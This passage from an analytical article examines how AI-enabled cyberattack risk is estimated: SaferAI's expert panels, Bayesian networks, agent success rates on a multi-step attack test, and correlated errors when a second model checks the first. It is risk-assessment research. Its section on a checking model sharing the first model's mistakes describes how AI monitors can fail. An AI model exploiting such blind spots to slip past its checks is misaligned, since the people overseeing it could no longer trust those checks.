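For attacks that use AI, a panel of experts estimates how each probability changes as the AI improves. They estimate how likely the attacker is to complete a stage if a given benchmark task is the hardest that the AI can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its ransomware model, and nine took part. Each had to estimate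 ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates per round.

To save time, the panel did not estimate stages that already had a probability of at least 0.85 without AI. The ransomware model has six such stages, two of them certain. Their most likely values multiply to 0.585, which would cap the attack's success rate even if AI made every other stage certain. The newer Mythos Preview's 0.60 is slightly above that limit.

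SaferAI asks experts to assume only that the previous stage succeeded. It argues that this is equivalent to assuming that all earlier stages succeeded, because the attack fails if any stage fails, but that reason does not establish the equivalence. The shortcut is exact if an attacker can complete a stage only after completing all the earlier ones. However, according to the cyber report, the stages need not be in the order in which the attack happens. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, where everyone tries every stage, the shortcut gives 0.276 instead of the correct 0.328.

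SaferAI handles disagreement between experts better because its simulation draws all the values for one run from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives each of six stages a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.5. Averaging the experts' answers at each stage and then multiplying gives 0.7⁶, or 0.12. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging the two products gives 0.27, because this method allows for one expert being right about every stage.

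Finer stages also have a drawback. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different way of carrying them out, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent attack. Estimating the total directly is not clearly better. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's work, someone replying to a sceptical reader concedes that experts interpret even narrow questions differently, but expects broader questions to demand more of their judgement.

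### What a Bayesian network adds

SaferAI models each attack as a Bayesian network in which the AI's benchmark score is an explicit common cause of the stages, because a more capable AI is likely to be better at several stages at once.

A network gives the same compound probability for one pathway as the chain rule with the same inputs. The network is more useful when evidence arrives partway through, as in the earlier example of a candidate whose chances improved with each stage passed. SaferAI's version is too simple for most updates of this kind. Murray and colleagues say it cannot be used to calculate the probability of success in one stage given success in any other.

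*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when the cyber risk from an AI model becomes intolerable, with AI-assisted phishing as the example. A network could combine benchmark scores, tests by human attackers and reports of real incidents, then update the estimate as new results arrive. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues add that large networks are hard to compute. A network also would not have made the 0.084 figure reliable, because it would still have used the doubtful stage estimates as inputs.

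### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, examined results from the evaluator METR on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. Success rates fell roughly as they would if an agent had a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. If h is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half of the time, its success rate on a task of length t is:

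2^(−t/h)

If longer tasks had proportionally more stages, all independent and equally difficult, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. But average success rates that fit this pattern don't prove that the stages are independent, since tasks also differ in difficulty.

AISI's test allows a rough check within a single long task. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, including the three runs that finished. The seven unfinished runs therefore averaged about 18 steps. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a 30 percent completion rate would require 96.3 percent per step, and unfinished runs would average only about 12 steps. GPT-5.5 shows a larger difference, with an average of about 19 or 20 steps in its eight unfinished runs, where the constant rate predicts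 11. (Anterola and colleagues list the average of 22 beside the May result of 6 in 10, but it probably belongs to the April version.)

Both models mostly failed late, which suggests that a few difficult steps stopped them. A few very long late steps could produce the same pattern, because the check treats all steps as equally long, whereas Ord's rate is per minute. An assessor who gave all 32 steps the same rating would miss the pattern in either case. If one or two steps cause most of the failures, the minimum rule can be nearly right even for a long pathway.

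### When one model checks another

Many AI systems use a second model to check the first, and the email agent's final check could work this way. Multiplying the two models' error rates assumes that they make mistakes independently.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

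The 60 percent covers only cases in which both models were wrong, so an assessor cannot use it as the conditional probability that the second model misses the first model's error. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of four-option questions wrong, and the second checks the first by answering the same question and comparing answers. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, they would agree on a wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 of the time, or 1.3 percent. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and they then agree 60 percent of the time, the figure is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 percent. The check would then miss more than four times as many errors as expected from the models' separate test results, and a company can measure this only by testing the second model on the first model's actual mistakes.

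Shared errors could affect the risk estimates too. For eight of its nine attack models, SaferAI replaced the human panel with five simulated experts, which were all the same language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) given different instructions. On the ransomware model, their stage probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, which Murray and colleagues say may reflect a lack of diversity rather than real agreement.
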